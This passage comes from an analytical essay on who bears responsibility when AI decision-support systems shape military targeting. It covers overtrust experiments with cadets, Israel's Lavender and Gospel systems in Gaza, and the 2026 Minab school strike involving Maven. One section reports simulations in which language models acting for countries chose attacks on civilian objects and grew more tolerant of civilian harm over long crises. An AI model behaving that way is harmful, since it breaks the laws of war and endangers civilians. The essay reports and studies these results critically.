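The estimated chance that someone would change an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The figure for the most knowledgeable is the least certain because few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

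For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, against 23% for the comparison group. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in training. This description made little difference to the comparison group. An army should want officers who respond to evidence of reliability.

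Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, so they had less reason to defer to the machine's advice. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, which is close to guessing. The two surveys were also three years apart, and people's experience of AI changed a good deal in that time.

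Kahn and colleagues avoid the main weakness of Douer and Meyer's measure by separating four outcomes: following good advice, following bad advice, rejecting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They call the rejection of good advice algorithm aversion and give the *Vincennes* as an example, arguing that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner. The example is doubtful, because Aegis did not identify aircraft by type and Lustig never looked at the altitude on his console.

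Commanders also take advice about what to value, such as how much risk their own troops should bear to spare civilians. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of advice with 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 41 of the cadets worked with a robot assistant in a simulated command centre, and the other 21 worked there with a human assistant. The cadets then had to choose who would die in an imaginary war. Saving more civilians meant sacrificing more soldiers, and the option with the fewest deaths overall killed only civilians.

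When the assistant advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, about half changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person). When the same assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot was as persuasive as the person, although some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

With groups this small, however, a real difference of 25 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Every cadet also received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group went without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had similar effects on moral choices. In that study, though, advice to follow a moral rule was persuasive, while advice to save the greatest number had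 little effect.

If machines and people are about equally persuasive, a commander misled by software is in much the same position as one misled by staff. The standards courts applied to Rendulic and Klein would then be a reasonable place to start.

### Is the interface a moral buffer?

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. A weapon's operator may be a thousand miles from the target and see it only on a screen. People also tend to treat computers as agents with a will of their own, so an officer may feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings's examples include a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and a hospital program that predicts when further treatment would be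 futile. A doctor using the hospital program could feel that the program had turned off the life support.

Cummings's evidence was mostly indirect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a stranger. According to Cummings, 70% refused when they could see the stranger, but only 35% refused when the stranger was out of sight. This supports her point about distance but not her point about computers, because a person gave the instructions. She also cited interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

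The hypothesis is that people feel less responsible when a computer advises them, and therefore take less care to avoid doing harm.

In a study from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had cadets play drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions shifted with the AI's advice, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

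If the AI influenced the cadets' decisions, they were contributing less, and they may have felt less responsible because they noticed this, not because they were hiding behind the machine. Douer and Meyer's students felt less responsible with a better machine, and they were mostly right. The drop in people's sense of responsibility would be a buffer in Cummings's sense if it was larger than the drop in their contribution, or if it made them careless.

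The evidence for carelessness comes mainly from civilians. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did gave significantly less. People who usually care about others were the most likely to involve it, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have already decided to be selfish and then used it as an excuse. The experiment also studied handing over a decision, which is different from taking advice on it.

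Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Holbrook's volunteers were reluctant to attack people they had first taken for civilians, even when a robot urged them to. In Tossell's study, no more than 8% of the cadets' written explanations resembled "just following orders", and such explanations were no more common with the robot than with the human. People may not admit to such a motive or be aware of it. Still, the evidence that advised people feel less responsible is stronger than the evidence that this makes them more willing to kill.

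Cummings also describes a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who had to justify their performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer faulty recommendations. If commanders behave the same way, Simpson's proposal to excuse them for following an approved system would probably make them check less carefully. The design of the screen may matter as well. Researchers interviewed for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* want interfaces that make it harder to "hide behind the machine", so they would presumably object to the cartoon dog.

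### Testing the advice itself

In all these experiments the researchers controlled how good the advice was. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) instead examined which targets language models choose. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 each acted for countries in a simulated crisis over many turns, and Drinkall ran 90 simulations across three regions of the world.

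All three models chose to attack civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 did so 0.90 times. Drinkall also scored the models' tolerance for civilian harm. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a model that seemed restrained in a short test could become less so in a long crisis.

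Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Whoever makes that choice therefore bears some of the responsibility before any commander sees a recommendation. A buyer who never ran such a test also could not easily claim to have been unaware of the risk.

The figures are weak evidence about systems now in service. The tests used commercial models with no military adaptation, and newer models have since replaced them. The models also made the decisions themselves in a game, with no officer to reject their choices. Drinkall offers the tests as a method that armed forces could repeat before deploying a model adapted for military use, and does not claim to predict how such a model would behave.

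### From the laboratory to a headquarters

None of these experiments tested serving commanders with authority to order a strike. The cadets were the closest to such commanders, and many of them will become officers, but they were students answering questions. Holbrook's results therefore do not show that commanders accept two-thirds of false target nominations.

The true figure could be lower, because a commander usually has more to go on than a photograph seen for less than a second. She can ask an analyst or a lawyer, may have hours to decide, and knows that people will die if she is wrong. The figure could also be higher, because a real system would be right far more often than Holbrook's robot. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 sound nominations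 in a row may therefore fail to question a bad one.

Experiments can, however, show that a machine's advice changed people's decisions, which an investigation of a real strike rarely can. After a strike, nobody knows for certain whether the commander would have approved it without the software. Holbrook and colleagues randomized when the robot disagreed, so they could be confident that its disagreement caused people to change their answers. Their results show that a recommendation based on no evidence can change a decision to kill, at least in a simulation.

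If most people would have made the same mistake in an officer's position, the mistake is weaker evidence that the officer was unusually careless. The officer can still be to blame, just as drivers who hit someone while looking at their phones are to blame even though most drivers sometimes do the same. The experiments give stronger grounds for blaming the people who arrange the work. Since researchers have published evidence that human reviewers often accept bad advice, an army can no longer treat a reviewer's failure to catch a false nomination as a freak event.

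An army could test its own officers by slipping false nominations into exercises and counting how many they catch. It would also need to count the good nominations they reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every false one. If the officers caught few and superiors who had seen the results changed nothing, those superiors would bear much of the blame for the next false nomination that got through.

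## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, is the best-known case of an army using decision-support systems to find targets in large numbers. Israeli intelligence officers say that reviewers approved names from Lavender, one of these systems, after about 20 seconds each. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reply that an analyst examines every target independently.

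Most of the allegations come from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. All the sources were anonymous. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test these claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

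### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as possible targets. According to the IDF (2024, last updated October 2026), the program combines data from many sources and suggests objects for an analyst to look into. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 "the machine" produced 100 in a day. The army reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it struck at most about 120 a day.

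The officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learns the characteristics of known members and looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of such characteristics, including changing phones often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

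The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. A program learns from examples of known members and from data on many people whose status is unknown. It has no set of confirmed civilians to learn from, so its results depend heavily on who counts as a known member.

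"Where's Daddy?" tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. The officers said that the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there, and that some strikes killed families when the target was out. The IDF's account of its tools covers the Gospel and Lavender but not "Where's Daddy?".

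### The reported figures

| | What officers told +972 Magazine | What the IDF says |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged by Lavender | As many as 37,000, most of them junior | Lavender is a database, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| Accuracy | 90% in a sample of several hundred names | The army regularly updates the database and verifies its data |
| Review of a junior target | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the person was male | An analyst examines each target independently and an authorised officer approves it |
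| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 in the first weeks, and five at one point | Commanders assess each strike individually, not by category |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a battalion or brigade commander | More than 100 on several occasions | The army does not strike if the expected harm is excessive |

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. A sample of a few hundred names gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. With 300 names, the usual margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

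The error rate may also have been above 10% when the list was longest. An accuracy of 90% would mean 33,300 correct names, but +972 Magazine reports that Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, so the two figures could both be right, but only if the program had found nearly every militant in Gaza, including junior ones whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war, according to a senior officer called B.

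Nobody has published how many of the wrongly listed people the army attacked. B. said that most of the mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking that the target was male would not catch these mistakes.

The limits on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the listed man and five civilians, and ten of the men are listed by mistake. The strikes kill 510 civilians. With a perfect list, the army would not carry out ten of the strikes and 60 of these people would live, but the other 450 would still die. An officer who served in a target operations room said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". That principle forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

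For comparison, +972 Magazine cites the US general Peter Gersten, who helped run the campaign against Islamic State. He said that low-level commanders were typically permitted no civilian deaths and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against attributing almost supernatural powers to the software. He argued that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. The arithmetic supports his argument on the civilian limits, though people also chose to use a program with a known error rate.

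### Can both accounts be true?

Most of the IDF's statements describe what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate if units ignored the procedures or commanders allowed exceptions. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the army wrote that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" under its directives. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name would have breached that duty.

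The accounts do conflict on two points. The army told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. But +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that the army had a predictive system of this kind, but not that officers approved its results without checking them.

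The accounts also conflict on civilian deaths. The officers said the army allowed a fixed number for every junior militant it targeted, but the army denies that it decides by category how many are acceptable.

The army gave more detail about checks on the Gospel in February 2024, when it answered a freedom of information request from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI). According to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the army said that the program shows analysts the information behind each recommendation, that they examine the intelligence independently, and that at least one other party reviews their decision. If this is true, the army has a better answer to the charge that its analysts could not have checked the recommendations, but an analyst who approved a bad target without looking at the sources would have less of an excuse. A former officer told +972 Magazine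 that a person looked over the Gospel's targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them.

RUSI's earlier commentary, *Israel’s Targeting AI*, argues that the army's lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day, and that human operators therefore know about and consent to every strike. RUSI's later commentary acknowledges that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. A lawyer's signature would not show that anyone had checked a name. One of the officers also said that the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for high civilian casualties.

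The officers' accounts also differ from one another. One said the limit for a junior militant was 15 civilians and another said 20. Several described the army giving blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If E. is right, far fewer strikes may have followed a 20-second check than the size of the list suggests. But officers in different units may have seen different things. Some of those who described the quick checks also defended them, and they had little reason to invent a practice that reflected badly on themselves.

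### Decisions made before the review

By the time a name reached B., other people had already made most of the decisions that determined whether the person would die.

In earlier wars, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and only after an officer had checked the evidence at length. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for bombing at home. It then had tens of thousands of potential targets, and the sources said it could not find them all without automation. Members of an armed group's military wing are generally lawful targets, as the IDF points out, but the law did not require the army to pursue all of them at home at once.

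Someone also had to define a militant for the program. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that they used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The program would have been more likely to flag other people whose phone use resembled theirs. A reviewer who checked only a target's sex could not have noticed that the target had been flagged for this reason.

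The score threshold determined how many people were on the list. B. said that on days when there were too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that at times the lists included police officers and civil defence staff. Lowering a threshold usually makes a list less accurate as well as longer. Suppose the army had tested a list of 20,000 names and found 90% of them correct, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, of which 70% were correct. The longer list would contain 7,100 wrong names instead of 2,000, an error rate of 19%, but an officer who still relied on the original test would believe the rate was 10%.

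Whoever lowered the threshold therefore had a duty to have the accuracy tested again. None of the officers described a second test, and the army has not said who set the threshold or what it was. Responsibility is easier to assign for this decision than for a single mistaken name, because the person who made it could see its effect on the whole list and presumably had more than 20 seconds to decide.

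The army also had limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. B. said the limit for a junior militant fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again. A limit of five made it hard to attack, he said, because a whole family at home would exceed it. The public accounts do not identify who set these limits. More is known about a strike on a senior commander, Ibrahim Biari, in the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) summarises testimony that former intelligence personnel gave to Haaretz. They said they knew Biari was under one of several occupied buildings but not which one, and that the army calculated that bombing them all would kill or wound about 100 people. One veteran said the decision went to the chief of staff and that intelligence staff later put the death toll at around 250.

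Pressure for more targets came from above. "They really shouted at us," B. said, and a member of the army's targeting division told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. According to a summary by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a later +972 investigation traces some of this pressure to the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reportedly told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said that he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings.

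Officers well below senior command made some important decisions. One officer said that when the pace of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". He said that in retrospect this was a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make such decisions. His superiors were responsible for letting him make it, but he can't claim that he was only carrying out their policy.

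### The officer with 20 seconds

B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If his account is right, a human was in the loop for each of these attacks but contributed almost nothing to the choice of target. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he could have known and done.

B. could not have known that a particular man was listed by mistake, because the check was not designed to reveal it. But he knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so after approving 50 names he should have expected around five to belong to people who were not militants. He seems to have had a fairly accurate idea of the program's reliability, unlike the volunteers in the overtrust experiments, who wrongly assumed that a robot was good at its task. He accepted an error rate that his superiors had already accepted.

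His control is harder to judge. The army did not require officers to look at the underlying intelligence, but +972 Magazine does not report that it forbade them to. The officers said, however, they had been told, in effect, to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer who spent an hour on each name would have had to explain why he was producing so few targets. Officers may also have had little freedom to dissent inside the intelligence service. Ynetnews relays a report that officers who criticised the adoption of AI were dismissed.

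Lack of time is a weak excuse here. B. said he did dozens of checks a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. Reviewing all 37,000 names for half an hour each would have taken 18,500 hours, which is under three weeks' work for 100 analysts on ten-hour days. Kochavi said the army's targeting division had hundreds of staff. Half an hour might not have settled every case, and trained analysts may have been scarce, since veterans told Haaretz that untrained reservists were arriving to look for targets. Even so, the army could probably have checked much more than a person's sex, which bears on whether it took the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

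An intelligence officer who defended the practice told +972 Magazine that only senior commanders were worth the time it took to verify a target, and that the army accepted the margin of error for junior militants. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to act and believed that a missile was coming at them. A junior militant at home with his family was rarely such an immediate threat. Checking would have let some militants get away, and the army decided that this was worse than killing some people by mistake. The officer who clicked "approve" did not make that decision, but he helped carry it out.

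B. offered a better defence, saying that he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier whose friend had just been killed. Human analysts may well have done worse than Lavender in those weeks. One of Haaretz's veterans said that staff marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook as a target. No published figure shows how often people working without the software were wrong. In a Washington Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald, the IDF says that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm. But the army could have used the program only to suggest names and given analysts time to investigate them, which is what it says it did.

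If the officers' account is accurate, B. deserves some blame, because he knew the error rate and kept approving names. The people who authorised the quick checks deserve more, because they also knew the error rate and had the power to change the procedure for everyone.

### What inquiries had established by late 2026

In February 2024, the army's lawyers told the Association for Civil Rights in Israel that the army's use of the Gospel fully complied with Israeli and international law. In April, the association asked the attorney general to set up an independent external inquiry. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the army was using four digital tools in Gaza that relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increased the risk of unlawful attacks. The organization's researchers had no more access to the systems than anyone else outside the army, and GRIP (2025) still found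 relatively little information about what data the systems used and how they processed it.

By August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had stood trial, according to TRT Haber's summary of +972 Magazine's findings. The international cases address other questions. Suchman notes that the International Court of Justice opened proceedings in January 2024 on South Africa's charge that Israel was committing genocide. That court judges states, so it can't convict the officer who lowered a threshold. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024, mainly over the deprivation of food and other essentials.

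In September 2026 Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's acronym for collateral damage. In it, 24 soldiers and intelligence officers with disguised faces and voices describe how they chose targets and authorised strikes on homes. Abraham also reported the Lavender investigation, and ETV Bharat's *Oscar-Winning Israeli Filmmakers' Documentary On Gaza War Premieres At Venice Film Festival* (2026) notes that the film builds on articles published since 2023. Some of the 24 may therefore have also spoken to +972 Magazine. The Haaretz testimony is better corroboration because another reporter gathered it. It supports the claims about low-ranking targets and high civilian limits, but Common Dreams's summary does not mention Lavender.

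The IDF rejected the film's claims and said nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or roles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims* (2026). The objection is reasonable, but the army has made it harder for witnesses to come forward. The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* (2026) reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "blood libel" and the military was considering legal action over the film and its sources.

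An independent inquiry could settle much of the dispute if it had access to the army's records. It could use logs of when officers opened and approved each name to work out how long the reviews took, and records of the threshold to establish who changed it and when. It would be harder to find out how many people Lavender wrongly marked as targets. According to TRT Haber's summary, the army recorded as a terrorist everyone who was killed after being flagged. If that is true, investigators could not identify the mistakes from the army's casualty records and would need other evidence to establish who each of the dead was.

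## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had prepared its targets with a decision-support system called Maven. A military database still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

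The Pentagon has investigated the strike with full access to its own records, but by late November 2026 it had not published its report, so most of the public evidence about the cause comes from an investigation Bloomberg published in September. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, more than two dozen current and former US officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* adds that some of them were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They were well placed to know its findings, though some may have wanted to shift blame to another office. Commercial satellite images of the school and a public statement by Palantir, which makes Maven, provide evidence that does not depend on these officials.

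### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, and Bloomberg counted 123 children killed. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a total of at least 175, and in May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180.

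Part of the difference may come from whom each source counts. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian report, attributes a breakdown of 156 deaths to the US congressman Thomas Massie: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Counting only the pupils and teachers gives 146.

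Such choices cannot explain a total of 175 or 180. Early totals after a building collapses often include missing people or count some of the dead twice, and news reports keep repeating them, but nobody has shown that this happened in Minab. Casualty monitors at Airwars spent months recording the names and ages of the dead from open sources. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the Associated Press used this work in its reconstruction and put the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

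### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by using AI to analyse drone video. According to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, it now combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and other intelligence. It classifies possible targets and suggests which weapons to use and in what order to strike. Officers can question it in ordinary language and simulate attacks. Senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours of the war.

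Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is one component of Maven. International Business Times reports that it helps with analysis and simulating scenarios. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* calls Claude the system's "brain" and states that Palantir built Maven on top of it. That cannot be right, because Maven is several years older than Claude.

It is unclear whether Claude had any part in the Minab strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites a New York Times report that the attack did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that uses Claude. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

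Maven can misread images. According to Pentagon data from 2024 quoted by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. The current version may be much better. But the Minab mistake came from false information already in a database, so a system that copied the entry perfectly would still have presented the school as a Guard facility.

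### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 builders had finished walls and entrances separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings on the ground for children's games.

The Insider collected online posts by people who said they were from Minab. One complained that the authorities had built the school inside the base compound, and another, who had helped clear the rubble, wrote that the school belonged to the Guard. These posts may help explain why the old classification could look plausible. But Guard ownership would not have made the school a lawful target, because the legal test is what a building contributes to military action, and the pupils would have been civilians whoever owned the school.

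The US military never updated its main targeting database to reflect the change. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some intelligence analysts noticed the new construction in 2019 but recorded it in a separate system that did not feed the targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. Investigators were examining why nobody had corrected the entry.

According to a June New York Times report cited by NDTV, the officials choosing targets used satellite images taken seven years earlier, in which the school did not appear. But that would date the images to about 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. The images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or they may have shown the school without anyone recognising it. The last possibility would reflect worse on the people who examined them.

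The war plan then left little time to discover the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming air assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in days, work that had previously taken weeks or months. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, says officials had added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was one of them.

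The effect of the deadline depends on how many people checked the targets, which nobody has published. If the work took five days and one team did it around the clock, the team had about seven minutes per target. Ten teams would have had over an hour for each one. So the deadline may have made proper checks impossible, or Central Command may just have needed more people to do them.

Maven relieved this pressure, but it also made the plan possible. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken several hours in earlier conflicts. Maven cut much of that work to minutes, but it did not speed up checks such as calling the person who had last studied the site.

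Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why. They may have assumed that a system holding so much data would compare it all, or somebody may have told them that it did. Either way, they took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which Klaus would call an error of omission.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) relays a more serious allegation. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. If the sources are right, the staff who received the warnings knew that some of the information was unreliable, so their failure went beyond trusting Maven too much. However, the reported warnings seem to have concerned targets in Iran generally, not the school.

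The site still went through several stages of human review, involving intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launched the missiles. Their number is less reassuring than it seems, because they probably worked mainly from the database entry and so repeated one opinion, like the staff in the warehouse case.

### The missing civilian-harm team

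Until 2025, specialists in preventing civilian deaths might have provided a more independent check. In 2019, after a series of strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan killed civilians, Congress directed the Pentagon to reduce such casualties. The Biden administration then created a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Its teams checked that proposed targets were military sites, warned about areas crowded with civilians and helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The legal scholar Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that about 166 people were hired.

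In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave senior commanders three options: cut 65% of the programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close it altogether. Defense One (2026) reports that nine chose the first and none wanted to close it. A letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), cites reports that Hegseth overruled military leaders and cut the staff at regional and other major commands by more than 90%. The cuts removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told ProPublica that the military had finally been getting serious about reform before the cuts forced him out.

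Reports differ on how many people remained on Central Command's team. The senators and a US official who spoke to NPR (2026) say it fell from ten to one. But ProPublica's article, republished by Talking Points Memo, adds that the Pentagon refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, cites The Economist as putting the team at one-third of its earlier strength. The figures may describe different dates, with the team falling to one and then growing back to three or four.

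According to Mehr's summary of Bloomberg's findings, nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the attack. A full team might well have caught the mistake. Reviewing 1,000 targets over five ten-hour days would have given one person three minutes per target, but ten people would have had half an hour for each, which is enough to look for a playground on a recent satellite image.

The database entry was already out of date by 2017 and stayed that way while the programme was fully staffed, so the cuts do not explain how it became wrong. The team had less reason then to check a site that nobody was about to bomb, but somebody responsible for the database should have checked it at some point in nine years.

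### People, software or the institution?

Palantir holds that the people who supplied and checked the intelligence were responsible. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Louis Mosley, who runs its business in Britain and Europe, had already told the BBC that responsibility for using such systems "always remains with the military organization". heise online also attributes the strike to outdated data and the wider targeting process.

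The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people, is good evidence for this view. The CIA had given the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still listed the embassy at an old address. That mistake happened without a language model or Maven. US planners could still have bombed the school in Minab if they had kept its entry on paper.

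But the software affected whether anyone would recheck the old entry before acting on it. Staff who expected Maven to find stale intelligence had less reason to look for it themselves. Without Maven, the military might also have had to choose fewer targets for the first day, and might have either dropped the school or spent longer reviewing it. Even if Maven worked as designed, as Palantir claims, the military could have relied on it too much by expecting it to make a check it was not designed to make.

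After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for reasons to rule the target out. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before February. It is not an admission that the earlier version was defective, and companies would be slower to improve their products if people treated improvements as admissions. Whether Palantir should have offered the check earlier depends partly on what the Pentagon had asked for and what the company had told users, and neither is public.

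Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and argues that the quality of that process matters more than whether it included AI. In her view, AI worsens familiar problems, such as bad data and people's tendency to see what they expect, and putting a human in the loop does not solve them because people defer to machines. The Pentagon had learned how to reduce these mistakes but then abandoned what it had learned.

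She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they also succeeded more often. Better intelligence could account for both trends, so they don't prove that protecting civilians makes a force more effective. But they still count against the view that protecting civilians must make a force less lethal.

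Crootof wrote in April, months before Bloomberg published its findings, and the later evidence mostly supports her. But one of her examples contains an error. She says the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* labelled an airliner as a fighter, when a crew member did. If anything, the correction helps her main argument, since the crew had correct data but a badly organised way of using it.

The three explanations are compatible because each concerns a different missed chance to catch the error. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries in a target database are out of date, and that the force has three independent checks that each catch 70% of these errors. Analysts study a new image, software compares the entry with other records, and a civilian-harm team reviews the site.

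| Checks in place | Expected number of false entries that get through |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 |
| Analysts and software, but no civilian-harm team | 1.8 |
| Analysts only | 6 |
| None, because the analysts believe that the software is checking | 20 |

The numbers are invented, and real checks are rarely independent, but the example shows why it is hard to say what fraction of the blame belongs to the software. The importance of the civilian-harm team depends on whether the other checks are in place. Losing the team lets through about one extra error if they are, and 14 if they are already gone.

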